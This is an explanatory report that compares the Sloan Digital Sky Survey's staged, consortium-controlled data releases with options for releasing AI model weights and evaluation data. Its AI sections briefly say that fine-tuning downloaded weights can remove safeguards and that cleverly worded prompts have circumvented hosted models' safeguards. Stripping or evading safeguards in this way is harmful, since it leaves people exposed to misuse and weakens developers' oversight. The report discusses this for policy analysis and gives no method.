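# Staged data releases in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey as a precedent for releasing AI model weights and evaluation data

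## What is being compared?

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) has been mapping the sky since 2000 and publishing its measurements for anyone to use. New observations go first to the consortium of institutions that pay for and govern the survey. The public gets them later in a data release, a numbered, fixed and documented version of the data that opens to everyone on a set date. The time before the release, when only consortium members may use the data, is called the proprietary period.

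A company that has trained a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model can keep it on its own servers, post the files for anyone to download, or choose something in between. It also has to decide what to do with the tests that show the model's capabilities. Sloan is an appealing precedent for the in-between options because it released a large and valuable body of data in stages. How far the precedent holds depends largely on what is released at each stage, and a catalogue of galaxies is quite different from an AI model.

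### The survey and its data

Sloan started with one 2.5-metre telescope at Apache Point Observatory in New Mexico. Its fifth generation, SDSS-V, began observing in 2020 and also uses a telescope of the same size at Las Campanas in Chile, which lets it observe the whole sky. *Sloan Digital Sky Survey-V* (2025) describes plans to observe more than seven million stars and over 700,000 objects relevant to the growth of giant black holes, and to map the gas between the stars across roughly a tenth of the sky.

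In SDSS, an image is a picture of celestial objects. A spectrum is a graph of how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. *Getting Started*, SDSS's guide for newcomers, explains that astronomers can use a spectrum to work out an object's composition, temperature and distance. A catalogue is a table of quantities that software has measured from the images and spectra, with a row for each object.

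The camera records a galaxy as a smudge of light, and software writes its position, brightness and size into the catalogue. When astronomers choose the galaxy as a target, an optical fibre carries its light to an instrument that spreads the light out by wavelength. More software then works out the redshift and adds it to the catalogue. Redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched the light, which makes it a guide to distance. Astronomers can then search the database for every galaxy within some range of brightness and redshift without opening any pictures.

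Software produces much of a catalogue, so the catalogue's values change when the software does. *The Twentieth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (SDSS Collaboration, Aghakhanloo and colleagues, 2026) describes reprocessing every SDSS-V optical spectrum from the previous release with a new version of the code. Without fixed release numbers, two astronomers working a year apart could not be sure they were using the same values.

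The Early Data Release of June 2001 included images of almost 14 million objects but only 54,008 spectra, according to its accompanying paper, *The Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (Stoughton et al., 2002). Data Release 20, from July 2026, has more than three million optical spectra from the survey's current generation.

SDSS was planned as a five-year survey, and its imaging camera retired in 2009, but the data releases have continued. SDSS lists twenty-one between 5 June 2001 and 30 July 2026, and more are coming. In the SDSS news release *Sloan Digital Sky Survey Launches Data Release 20*, the survey's director, Juna Kollmeier, mentions a week of talks about what will go into the next two. Staged releases have lasted through four changes of generation, each with new instruments and new scientific aims, which is good evidence that they suit astronomical data but not that they suit anything else.

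### Models, weights and tests

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training as the model runs on many examples. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes the weights as encoding what the model has learned. The weights are a working part of the model, whereas a catalogue of galaxies only describes them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

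An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but that term usually implies releasing more, including the training code and data, which most developers keep private. The weights are still valuable on their own, because someone who downloads them gets a trained model without paying to train it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

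The main alternative is hosted access. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or their own software and receive only the answers. The developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for everybody at once, and cut off a customer. The developer can do none of this with copies that people run on their own machines, and nobody can recall those copies. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use to one whose weights, code and training data are freely available to everyone. At one of the middle levels, customers can train a hosted model further for their own purposes but never receive the weights.

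Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. People use it to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting, or to a language that the original developer neglected. They can also use it to remove safeguards, which developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters, are separate software around the model. A person with the weights can train the refusals away and leave out the filters. NTIA notes that users have also got past the safeguards on hosted models with cleverly worded prompts, and that fine-tuning through the developer's own interface can weaken them. However, a host is still in a position to notice these attempts.

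A staged release opens a model or a dataset in steps, but writers on AI define the steps differently. Bengio and colleagues describe release to progressively larger groups of users. NTIA describes releasing information and components over time, so that risks can emerge at one stage before access widens. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the early example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. Releases can therefore be staged by size, audience, kind of access, component or date, and Sloan stages its releases by audience and date.

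One way to stage a release by audience is a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders, such as the people who secure important software, can use a model before the public can. The window's value depends on whether attackers have a substitute, meaning another model with comparable capabilities. They might have stolen or copied one, or a rival developer might have released one.

Developers could also publish evaluation data, which consists of the questions, answers, transcripts and results that people use to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Much of it takes the form of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can compare models. Incident reports, which record failures and misuse, are closely related but come from events rather than tests. Evaluation data is the nearest thing in AI to a Sloan catalogue, since it is mostly a record of measurements.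 But publishing a test question can spoil it, while publishing a star's brightness has no effect on the star. If test questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model's score rises without a matching gain in ability. This is called contamination, and the usual protection is to keep a held-out set of questions private.

### Five features of the Sloan pattern

The survey's data releases combine five practices, each of which could be adopted without the others. This report considers them separately because some might carry over to AI and others might not. The division into five is for ease of analysis, and the survey does not describe its own work this way.

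1. Release in increments on a schedule. Data come out in numbered batches, at intervals that the survey plans ahead. An early distribution plan from SDSS allowed for a longest delay of a year and a half, falling to one year.
2. Full documentation. Each release has a paper that describes the data and how the survey collected them. Software versions, tutorials and a help desk back it up.
3. Access over the internet. Anyone can search the catalogue online, download files, or run an analysis on computers that already hold the data.
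4. A consortium that controls early access. The Astrophysical Research Consortium manages the survey for its member universities and institutes, whose scientists can use the data before the public can.
5. Eventual release of everything as the default. Each release is also cumulative, so Data Release 20 contains the spectra from all the earlier phases.

The third item, working on the survey's servers, has nearly the opposite purpose from hosted access to an AI model, though the two look much alike. Sloan lets astronomers work next to the data because the archive is so large. It passed a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, some time ago, according to *Sloan Digital Sky Survey-V*. Anyone can download the same public files instead. An AI developer that offers only hosted access lets people use the model but keeps them from downloading the weights.

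Releasing everything is the most demanding item on the list, and even Sloan makes exceptions. *Sloan Digital Sky Survey-V* mentions specially calibrated spectra, useful for weighing black holes, that will be released with scientific articles rather than in the standard releases. Still, the default is to release data, and leaving any out calls for an explanation. AI has no general presumption of this kind for weights, and a developer can keep a model closed permanently.

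In practice, a developer can also adopt some of these features without others. It can write a thorough model card, a document that sets out a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, and never release the weights. NTIA recommends such documentation for closed models too. That would be Sloan's second feature without its fifth. A developer can also release weights while saying almost nothing about how it made them.

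### Who has linked the two fields

The clearest link is *OpenML* (Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues, 2014), which presented the survey as a model for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The paper criticised machine learning researchers for publishing their experiments only in highly summarised form. Code and data were often missing, so other people had to start from scratch and sometimes could not repeat the experiment at all.

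Vanschoren and colleagues gave Sloan as one example of a better way of working. After a limited period of members-only use, the survey had shared its data with astronomers everywhere, and thousands of discoveries had followed. They argued that a telescope like Sloan's collects more data than any one person can take in, so it is useful to have many people asking questions that the survey's own scientists did not anticipate. They also pointed out that sharing gave the survey's scientists more citations and a better case for continued funding.

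OpenML, the website they built, applies this thinking to machine learning experiments. One researcher uploads a dataset, and the site gives it a version number. Another defines a task on that dataset, with a fixed split between training and test examples. Others download the task, run their own methods on it and upload the predictions. The server scores every entry in the same way, so the results can be compared and pooled. A common method that combines many decision trees should do at least as well with more trees, but the pooled results showed that it did worse on some tasks.

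OpenML is a real precedent for sharing evaluation data, but a much weaker one for releasing weights. Users could upload trained models, but the paper's examples used methods such as decision trees, which are very different from a system that might help someone mount a cyberattack. The paper also draws on only part of the Sloan pattern. It gives the members-only period half a sentence and focuses on the openness that followed, so it supports sharing more but offers little guidance on whether to share in stages.

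Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies the survey's release pattern to the weights of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Any judgment about how well the pattern fits them is therefore an inference from separate evidence about each field.

Proposals for staging the release of weights exist, but they start from a different premise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of openness, in which how far a developer opens a model depends on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. The Sloan survey releases its data once the proprietary period is over and the data are ready, without anyone first having to show that publication is safe.

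## How did the Sloan survey stage its releases, and what came of it?

Before publishing any data, Sloan's planners had to decide when it was finished and how long outsiders should then wait for it. They worked this out in SDSS's *Data Distribution Plan*, which dates from around the start of observing in 2000. Their schedule depended a lot on how the telescope worked.

### When data counted as finished

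Sloan covered each part of the sky twice, first to photograph it and later to take spectra. Astronomers used the images to choose galaxies and quasars (very bright galaxy centres powered by black holes) as targets, then drilled a plate with a hole for each target's optical fibre.

The planners identified two "points of no return". The first came when the images were good enough for choosing targets, and the second when the spectra were good enough to declare a patch of sky done. They treated the first as especially firm because reprocessing the images after the survey had drilled plates and taken spectra would obscure why each object was in the sample.

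Suppose the survey takes a spectrum of every galaxy above a certain brightness, and new software then measures some galaxies as slightly fainter and others as slightly brighter. Some galaxies that already have spectra would no longer qualify, and some without spectra now would. Studying how galaxies cluster requires knowing exactly how the sample was chosen, and the planners thought reprocessing might force them to throw some spectra away. But they couldn't spend as long as they liked on calibration (the conversion of raw readings into standard units), because they needed finished images before they could drill the next plates.

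The delay before publication was counted from the points of no return, not from the night of the observation. The planners compared this to baseball, which measures time in innings, and made no promise about how long data would take to reach those points.

### From the telescope to the public

SDSS proposed to gather everything that had passed a point of no return by 1 July each year into one batch. Yearly batches would give the archive meaningful version numbers, and the July cut-off suited the survey, which observed mostly between January and June. The first two batches would come out 18 months after their cut-off, the next after 15 months, and later ones after a year. The planners cited COBE, a satellite that measured the afterglow of the Big Bang, as a project with a similar policy.

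An individual image could take much longer than 18 months to be published. The planners expected calibration to take about six months at first. At that pace, an image from November 2000 would have been ready around May 2001, in time for the July cut-off, and published in January 2003, a little over two years after it was taken. An image from February 2001 would have missed the cut-off, joined the July 2002 batch and been published in January 2004, a wait of almost three years. The spectra of its galaxies had to pass separate checks and could be published in an even later batch.

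In practice the survey seems to have released data faster than this, at least later on. Data Release 4 (DR4) came out on 29 June 2005 and included observations from as recently as June 2004. Its newest data was therefore about a year old, and if the previous batch stopped in June 2003, the oldest of the new data was about two years old.

SDSS (2008) listed the planned and actual dates of the early releases side by side:

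| Release | Planned | Actual | Objects in imaging catalogue | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Data Release | July 2001 | 5 June 2001 | 14 million | 54,008 |
| DR1 | January 2003 | 4 April 2003 | 53 million | 186,250 |
| DR2 | January 2004 | 15 March 2004 | 88 million | 367,360 |
| DR3 | October 2004 | 27 September 2004 | 141 million | 528,640 |
| DR4 | July 2005 | 29 June 2005 | 180 million | 849,920 |
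| DR5 | July 2006 | 28 June 2006 | 215 million | 1,048,960 |
| DR6 | July 2007 | 28 June 2007 | 287 million | 1,271,680 |
| DR7 | November 2008 | 31 October 2008 | 330 million | 1,640,960 |

By September 2000, the Sloan survey had set dates for its first six releases, from the Early Data Release to DR5. It met four of them, a respectable record for a project whose software was still changing. The exceptions were DR1 and DR2, which were each two or three months late. When *Data Organization in the SDSS Data Release 1* (Thakar, Szalay and colleagues, 2003) described the preparations for DR1, the target had already moved to the spring. DR6 and DR7 also met their planned dates, but this is weaker evidence of punctuality because those dates come from a document of May 2008, when DR6 had been public for almost a year.

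### Why accounts of the delay differ

People connected with the survey have given different figures for the delay. Alex Szalay, who built the survey's archive, gave it as two years in one passage of his version of the distribution plan, *Public Distribution of the SDSS Data*, and as 18 months in others. The two years may be left over from an earlier proposal, or they may count from the observation itself and include six months of calibration before the 18-month wait.

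The project's governing rules, the Astrophysical Research Consortium's *Principles of Operation for the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2000), contain a tighter commitment. The member institutions intended to publish data within 18 months of collecting it, and later within about a year. DR1 seems to have missed this target. If data collection for DR1 ended in July 2001, even its newest observations were 21 months old at release.

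Szalay (2018), in *From SkyServer to SciServer*, recalled that the data were to become public after a six-month proprietary period. No figure that short appears in either version of the plan or in the governing rules, but he was describing the project's beginnings in the early 1990s and may have had an older intention in mind. He added that most proprietary periods ended up close to zero, because the people making the dataset almost always got it at the same time as the public. That could be true even with a year between observation and release, if processing and checking took up most of that time.

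Early in the survey, though, members were able to do important work with data that the survey did not yet consider ready for release. Outside experts who reviewed the project for SDSS (2000) noted that members had already used its data to find eight of the ten most distant quasars then known. The public did not get any substantial data for another ten months.

### The Early Data Release

Many astronomers doubted at first that Sloan would give its data away, and Szalay remembers that it took several years to convince them. The Early Data Release was partly meant to show good intentions. In *Open Data in Scientific Settings*, Pasquetto, Sands and colleagues (2016) drew on interviews with 134 people from the survey's first two phases. They found that the team also meant the release as an act of good faith towards the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that helped fund the project.

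Szalay proposed to open this release in two phases. In the first, anyone could browse pictures on the web, click on an object to see its catalogue entry, run simple searches and download a compact version of the catalogue. For one small area of sky, about ten times the size of the full moon, the survey would publish everything it had, including its internal files. In the second phase, users would get a much more powerful search engine and a server for cut-out images of individual objects.

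The second phase would require a username and password. Szalay's reason was "to make the support more manageable", as he expected the search engine alone to take up almost half of one person's time with advanced queries and other questions. The survey would hand out accounts in consultation with its funders, and might loosen the rules once it knew how much work was involved. Staging the kind of access in this way resembles an AI developer opening a model to approved users first, but the survey's purpose was to limit the number of people asking for help to what a tiny staff could handle.

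The outside reviewers disliked the idea of restricting access with passwords. They told SDSS that astronomers would benefit most if they could use the whole archive without restriction and compare it with catalogues from other telescopes. They added that passwords would create extra work, especially if Fermilab, the US physics laboratory that was to host the data, had to tighten its computer security. They also thought that members did not need the protection, because members would "inevitably have a substantial lead" whatever the release policy.

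The release opened on 5 June 2001. SDSS (2001) announced 500 gigabytes of images and called it the biggest data release ever in astronomy. The tools SDSS listed included an interface with direct access to the cut-out images, which Szalay had reserved for his second phase. It is unclear whether the survey ever used the passwords.

### What the public received

The distribution plan covered ten products, and their sizes varied enormously. At one end was the redshift catalogue, at 2 gigabytes, which the planners thought people might one day send as an email attachment. At the other were the full corrected images, at 15 terabytes, or 7,500 times as much. These were some of the others:

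- a compact catalogue of positions, brightnesses and colours (60 gigabytes)
- the full catalogue, with many more measurements of each object (400 gigabytes)
- the extracted spectra (60 gigabytes)
- cut-out images of every detected object (1.5 terabytes)

The planners intended to release the two smaller catalogues on CD-ROM and most of the rest online. The corrected images would stay on tape, and the planners did not expect to distribute them widely even among members. In effect, the survey put its effort into the products most useful for their size. Szalay noted in his version that hard disks were getting cheaper so quickly that the images might go online after all.

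SDSS planned to post some information about the state of the survey with almost no delay, including which strips of sky it had observed, how much data it had processed, and the weather and instrument logs. This would let outsiders see roughly what data was coming well before they could use it.

The paper that accompanies each release is also its official academic record, according to SDSS's *data release publications* page. Researchers cite the paper for the release they used, so readers can tell which version of the data a result is based on.

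### Fixed editions and corrected errors

Szalay compares each fixed release to an edition of a book. The survey kept old releases available when it published new ones, so the same search of Data Release 3 would always give the same answer. A student could start and finish a thesis on one release without the data changing, and others could rerun the searches behind an old paper.

This takes extra storage. If each year adds the same amount of data and every release includes all the earlier data, then N yearly releases take up 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 years' worth of space. Five releases need room for fifteen years of data. Szalay found the second year the hardest, because the data doubled. After that, disk prices fell faster than the data grew.

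Fixed editions also gave the survey an orderly way to correct mistakes. SDSS later described the processing in DR1 as a "beta", or trial version. For DR2, it reprocessed everything in DR1 and the parts of the Early Data Release that met its standards for the official survey. This fixed bugs in the brightness measurements and greatly improved the calibration of the spectra.

So the survey did go back over its images, although the planners had spoken of points of no return. They had allowed for this by planning to keep every version of the calibrations, including those used to choose targets. An astronomer could then use the improved brightness measurement for a galaxy and still look up the older calibration used to select it.

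Scientists found other faults when they used the data for demanding work. While studying weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them, researchers noticed that the catalogue had about 5% too few faint objects close to bright galaxies. The software had overestimated the sky's brightness there. SDSS described the problem in the documentation for DR4 so users could allow for it. The survey was willing to publish data with known flaws as long as it explained them.

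### Search tools

The archive's builders decided early on to offer a clickable map of the sky as well as web forms, which let users fill in the details of a search but not change its design. About a year later, Szalay and his colleagues visited a US biological database centre, where the director showed them an article arguing that forms limit scientists to the kinds of search a programmer has thought of. This persuaded them to let anyone write their own queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Many people warned that no astronomer would want to use it. To help users, the team posted 20 worked examples, each with a question in plain English, the query that answered it and an explanation of about a page. Astronomers copied the nearest example and altered it step by step.

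Some users ran searches that returned millions of rows, which took seconds to find but minutes to send over the internet. The team therefore gave users private databases on the survey's own computers, where they could store results, combine them with their own tables and share them with colleagues. This made the system about ten times as efficient and let astronomers without much computing power work on the full catalogue.

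### The schedule today

SDSS has not kept up its yearly releases. According to its *data releases* page, DR18 came out on 19 January 2023 and DR19 on 10 July 2025, almost two and a half years later. DR20 followed on 30 July 2026. SDSS announced that DR20's new optical spectra run up to 2 February 2025, so the most recent of them had waited almost 18 months. That is close to the delay that the planners wanted for the first releases but hoped would not last.

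SDSS now releases different kinds of data on different schedules. It added optical spectra of about 1.5 million stars to DR20 but left the infrared spectra unchanged from DR19. The release also includes maps of six regions, mostly clouds of gas, as a preview of a much larger set. The survey's own scientists contributed 18 catalogues of extra measurements, and new tutorials run on the survey's servers. Anne-Marie Weijmans, who coordinates the data products, wants the data to be "publicly usable" as well as publicly available.

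### Why the survey waited

The planners said the delay was meant to protect data quality. The system was complicated, and they expected to check the calibrations repeatedly. If they found a serious fault in the first half of the survey, they would still have time to redo the calibrations completely. The outside reviewers, also worried about quality, complained that the SDSS team had not explained how it would validate and document its final data. They wanted the team to define tests that the data must pass before release.

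The governing rules gave members priority by requiring them to protect one another's "data rights" until publication, but neither version of the plan gives this as a reason for delaying releases. The Astrophysical Research Consortium had undertaken the survey on the understanding that all its scientists would benefit, and other institutions had invested heavily in it. The early releases could have come out sooner if quality had been the only concern, since the planners expected the compact catalogue to be ready about six months after an observation. Part of the remaining wait was for further checks. The documents don't show how much of it was for the members' benefit.

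Funding affected what the survey released more than when it released it. In its plan, SDSS expected people who requested data to pay for their own discs and tapes, and to submit a formal proposal for requests that needed unusual resources. Full access to the larger products depended on raising more funds.

Neither version of the plan mentions anyone using the data to do damage, and neither do the governing rules or the reviewers' report. The closest is the reviewers' remark about computer security at Fermilab. When the team opened the archive to free-form queries, people warned of denial-of-service attacks, which swamp a server with requests, but Szalay reports no major abuses. Sloan delayed its releases to improve the data and reward the people who paid for it, so the success of those delays is no evidence that a similar delay would keep something dangerous from people who would misuse it.

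### Papers, users and costs

Outsiders started using the data almost at once. *Tracing Luminous and Dark Matter with the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* reports that the first paper based on the Early Data Release appeared online 16 days after the data did. The survey's own members had written more than 200 papers by March 2004, but their spokesperson, Michael Strauss, said in Spaceflight Now's *Six-terabyte sky catalog released to public* that there was far more to discover than they had the time or people for.

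By 2018 the total had passed 7,000 refereed papers, with over 350,000 citations. Szalay writes that outsiders produced many more of these papers than members did, but gives no percentage. More than 8,000 people had registered for the private databases, in a field with about 15,000 professional astronomers worldwide.

The public also used the data. Microsoft (2003), which supplied the database software for SkyServer, the survey's main public website, reported that the site drew more than a million visitors in a little over two years. In 2007 Szalay and his colleagues helped launch Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort Sloan galaxies by shape. More than 200,000 people classified nearly a million galaxies. Some also used SkyServer to investigate objects that puzzled them. In two cases this led to published research, including the discovery of the "green peas", a class of small galaxies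 that form stars at an extreme rate.

Distributing the data was cheap compared with collecting it. For the first year, Szalay budgeted about $165,000 for hardware, six and a half months of work to set up the services and one full-time person to support them. For each of the next three years he allowed $100,000 and a little over two full-time staff. The reviewers thought this was too low. They also doubted that 14 people at Fermilab could process the data, since a simpler infrared survey employed about 18.

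They were right to worry about the software. The project's original budget was $25 million, including $2 million for software. The final cost was over $100 million, and Szalay attributes close to a third of that to software, data processing and data management, which turned raw observations into something that strangers could use.

Szalay also estimated the monetary value of the results. A typical US research grant of $100,000 a year produces two papers if it goes well, or one paper per $50,000. He doubled this to cover the cost of shared facilities and multiplied by 7,000 papers to get $700 million. All the Sloan projects combined cost less than $200 million. The comparison is rough at best, because it treats a paper's usual cost as its value and leaves out the grants that paid astronomers to write papers with Sloan data.

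### What "open" left out

The survey committed to openness in 1989, when its first set of principles promised the public a reliable and easily used database, but it was less clear what that commitment covered. Pasquetto and colleagues found that in practice openness applied mainly to processed data from the official releases. It did not extend in the same way to raw data, intermediate versions or the new catalogues that astronomers made from Sloan data for their own research. Those catalogues tended to stay on university networks and personal computers, and the survey had no policy for preserving or sharing them.

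The team's reasons for openness were partly self-interested. Besides saving telescope time and serving education, it wanted feedback from a wider range of users and continued funding from the National Science Foundation. A survey with practical reasons to publish on time is more likely to do so than one that relies on goodwill.

In *Managing Astronomy Research Data*, Sands (2017) traced how the meaning of "the data" changed. Early documents used the term for everything the survey produced, including the information needed to run the telescope. After the first few releases, the "science archive" meant only what the survey prepared for outside users.

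The confusion had practical effects when the second phase of the survey ended in 2008. After two years of discussion about what the archive contained, two university libraries signed similar agreements to look after it for five years. Both kept the processed files and the searchable database. One also took the help desk and the administrative records, and the other took the raw data and the software. Sands concluded that each library had interpreted the archive according to its own interests and resources. A promise to release "everything" therefore depends on a clear list of what that includes, and Sloan's list was open to interpretation even among people who had negotiated it.

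### Staging or openness?

We can't tell how much of Sloan's success came from releasing the data in stages and how much from releasing it at all. There was no second Sloan that published on a different schedule, so the papers and citations are evidence only for the arrangement as a whole. But we can compare what happened with the likely alternatives.

Staging the releases gave people years more use of the data than a single release at the end would have. Szalay dates the completion of the original programme to 2008, by which time outsiders had been using Sloan data for seven years and Galaxy Zoo was already running. Staging also let the survey team hear about problems while it was still processing data and fix them in the next release.

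The other alternative was to publish data as soon as the software had produced a usable catalogue. Outsiders would have started sooner, but with rougher measurements that might change from week to week. Yearly editions avoided that and made results easy to reproduce. The long wait before each edition is harder to defend on grounds of quality, because DR1 came out 21 months after its apparent cut-off and still contained trial processing that took another release to correct. The reviewers had argued in 2000 that early publication would improve the data by exposing it to full scrutiny.

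Most of the benefits to outsiders depended on the data being public. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers needed pictures of galaxies, and it mattered little to them whether the pictures came in one batch or six. Staging probably made little difference to many of the 7,000 papers either.

The main argument for the proprietary period is financial. Early access plausibly persuaded universities to pay for the survey, and without their money there might have been much less data to release. More than twenty institutions still support the survey. But nobody has measured how many would have joined without early access, and members would have had an advantage anyway because they know the instruments and software.

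## Who controlled Sloan data before it became public?

The survey gave its members early access to data, so it needed rules about who could use unreleased data and how. The rules for the first public releases were the Principles of Operation, which the Astrophysical Research Consortium approved on 21 November 2000, replacing versions from 1990 and 1996.

### How the consortium ran the survey

The consortium's Board of Governors had ultimate responsibility. It approved the annual budget, requests for outside money and the entry of new institutions. Each new institution had to accept the Principles in writing. An Advisory Council of representatives from the member institutions advised the Board. The council voted by simple majority, including on whether to recommend a new institution to the Board.

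The Board appointed a Director for a fixed term to run the survey. The Director delegated publication guidelines and dealings with the outside world to a Spokesperson. In practice, the Spokesperson kept track of how people used the data, and the Director could penalise anyone who broke the rules.

Eleven institutions belonged to the survey in 2000, in three classes:

| Class | Institutions | What they owed | Scientists with access | Advisory Council |
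|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full members | Chicago, Johns Hopkins, Princeton, Washington, Institute for Advanced Study | Ultimate responsibility for finishing the survey and its archive | Unlimited | Two votes each |
| Partners | Fermilab, US Naval Observatory, a group of Japanese institutions | A share of that responsibility, limited by agreement | Number set by agreement | Two votes each |
| Affiliates | Two Max Planck institutes, New Mexico State | An agreed contribution in cash or in kind | Number set by agreement | One seat, no vote |

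Institutions that took on more of the risk got more access and influence. The full members promised to finish the survey, which was a serious commitment because it went far over budget.

### Who could see unreleased data

The Principles called scientists with full access "participants" and let them use the whole archive for any project. At the consortium's own universities, a participant had to be a full-time scientist with a PhD who received at least half their salary from the university. They also had to be senior enough to lead their own research projects, or have done the equivalent of two years' work for the survey. Other institutions set their own definitions of a participant in their agreements with the consortium. The Director could also give full access to a scientist elsewhere who had made an exceptional contribution.

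Students and postdoctoral researchers needed a participant at their own institution to sponsor them. The sponsor was responsible for how they used the data and could withdraw the sponsorship at any time. Access depended on where a person worked, so a participant who moved to a university outside the survey would lose it unless the Director made an exception.

An astronomer at an outside institution could apply to be an external collaborator. The applicant needed a sponsor and had to bring something useful to the survey, such as special expertise or time on another telescope. The Spokesperson assessed the request, and a small management committee decided whether to approve it. Approval allowed only that person to use a limited portion of the data, and only for the proposed project. One example in SDSS's current *External Collaborator Policy* is a scientist who has devised an efficient way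 to search the catalogue for a particular kind of object.

### Publishing with unreleased data

Participants had to tell the Spokesperson when they started any project they expected to publish. The Spokesperson listed each project's subject, the people involved and the likely duration, and kept a similar list of students' theses. Anyone seeking more than $30,000 for research with unreleased data had to list the grant proposal a month before submitting it.

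Finished manuscripts went to the Spokesperson at least three weeks before submission to a journal. Any participant could ask to become an author, and the team was expected to agree if the person had made a significant contribution. People who had done exceptional work in building the survey, known as builders, could add their names to any of its scientific papers.

The Director could delay a paper if its authors had not listed the project in time or if the work was not technically ready. An author who submitted results from unreleased data without notifying the collaboration could lose all access to the data. Anyone who objected to a ruling could appeal to the Advisory Council, which decided by majority vote.

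Later phases of the survey adjusted these rules. SDSS (2009) put the people who did the analysis at the front of author lists, because alphabetical order might give members little reason to analyse data quickly instead of waiting for its release. It also allowed the head of its planet-hunting programme to delay a paper announcing a possible new planet by up to six months if the evidence looked weak, because a false claim could have damaged the programme's credibility.

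### What ended when the data came out

The data access and publication rules applied only to unreleased data. Once data were released, anyone could publish work based on them without a sponsor or the survey's permission. SDSS treats its released data as being in the public domain.

The one exception was projects that members had started before the release, which still had to go through the internal publication procedure. SDSS described this as standard practice since the survey's first two phases. Without this rule, a team could have analyzed the data early, then waited for the release to skip its colleagues' review.

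A separate agreement with the National Science Foundation set out which data would become public and when, so the members did not have sole control over the release date. The experience of ROSAT, a German X-ray satellite that surveyed the whole sky within six months of its launch in 1990, suggests that such a commitment was worth having. In November 1998, AIP's *Space Scientists Split on Proprietary Data Rights* reported that astronomers were still waiting for the full survey data, although the team had published a catalogue of bright sources. The team had broken no agreement. It was short of staff, and Wolfgang Voges, who led the analysis, wanted to make the data more consistent so that people would not draw the wrong conclusions.

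Checking can go on almost indefinitely, so it helps to have a deadline that the people doing it can't move by themselves. Voges thought a proposed collaboration with Sloan might force the ROSAT team to finish.

### Why the rules were enforceable

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members broke the rules or lost access, so we can't measure how well the system worked. But members had strong incentives to comply.

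Misuse of Sloan data would have been hard to hide. The unreleased measurements came from one telescope, and an astronomer could benefit from them mainly by publishing a paper, which would reveal their source. The collaboration also had only eleven institutions, and their scientists could all look up who was working on what.

A scientist who was caught early and lost access would miss most of the survey's planned five years of data while colleagues carried on publishing. A student or postdoc could also lose the support of their sponsor, who was often their supervisor. The threat of losing access would have been weaker near the end of the survey, when there was less new data to miss.

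A leak would have done little damage. A rival might have beaten a member to a discovery, or published an error caused by poor calibrations, but the data was going to be public within a few years anyway. The Principles included no rules on computer security, and the consortium could rely mostly on trust. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could use them in secret, so any organization that took on the consortium's role in AI would need much stronger protection.

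### Buying access today

The survey now sells access at fixed prices. The Astrophysical Research Consortium's *Principles of Operation for SDSS-V* (2017) set the price of full membership at $1.15 million, usually paid in instalments. Membership covers any number of scientists and students at an institution. A smaller department can buy individual places for $230,000 each. Each place typically covers one named scientist and one postdoc. A department needs three places to get a vote on the Advisory Council, but several institutions can pool their places and share a vote.

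An institution can also gain access by contributing equipment or labour that the survey would otherwise have to pay for. A scientist at a non-member institution can earn full access with about a year of full-time work on the survey's infrastructure. People who do that much work can also become "architects" (the successors to the builders), which gives them the right to be named as an author on any scientific paper based on unreleased data.

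The Astrophysical Research Consortium also has more leverage over members than it did in 2000. An institution that misses a payment typically loses its rights to data taken after the due date. If one of its scientists breaks the rules and the survey revokes that scientist's membership, the institution gets no refund. Members can't promise funders that they will release data ahead of the schedule the survey draws up in consultation with its funding agencies.

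SDSS tells outsiders that its members get "the first opportunity" to do science with the data. A request to bring in an external collaborator can take a month or longer, although the survey tries to answer urgent requests within ten days. Outsiders need approval even to help write a telescope proposal that contains the coordinates of unreleased objects. However, SDSS's *Publication Policy* encourages members to announce short-lived events quickly so that other astronomers can observe them.

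Prices are going up for the next phase, which should start observing in 2027. SDSS's *After Sloan-V (AS5) Joining Document* (2026) sets full membership at $1.25 million, with large discounts for paying early. An institution that paid in full before 15 August 2026 owed $781,250, and one that pays between then and 15 February 2027 owes $961,538. The discounts reward institutions for taking a risk on a project that might still be cancelled, but they also let a university with cash to spare get the same access for over a third less.

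### The dispute over proprietary periods

One objection to this system is that it makes outsiders wait and lets wealthy institutions buy a head start. Someone whose university can't spare $230,000 might have a good idea for using the data. *Challenges facing young astrophysicists* (2009) argued that the usefulness of data depends on the creativity of the scientists who have access to it, but still accepted a "reasonable proprietary period" before release. It also proposed grants for privately funded collaborations, which might otherwise have no reason to release anything.

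Delaying a data release does the most harm when the observed object is changing. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), on coordinated observations of short-lived cosmic events, calls for immediate release of all data from observing plans that the community has agreed on. If one telescope's team keeps its measurements private, astronomers at other telescopes can't decide where to point before the event fades.

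The traditional defence is that people who build instruments deserve to use them first. David Burrows, an astronomer who builds space hardware, told AIP that builders publish little during the years of construction. They had relied on publishing many papers after launch, which mattered to anyone seeking a permanent job. France Córdova, a former chief scientist of NASA and an instrument builder, replied that builders have an advantage anyway because they know their instruments best.

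Sloan's practice of adding builders to author lists partly addresses Burrows's concern. But the builders' right to authorship depends on the proprietary period, because the survey can't require outsiders to add authors to papers based on public data. Builders can expect only citations from those papers.

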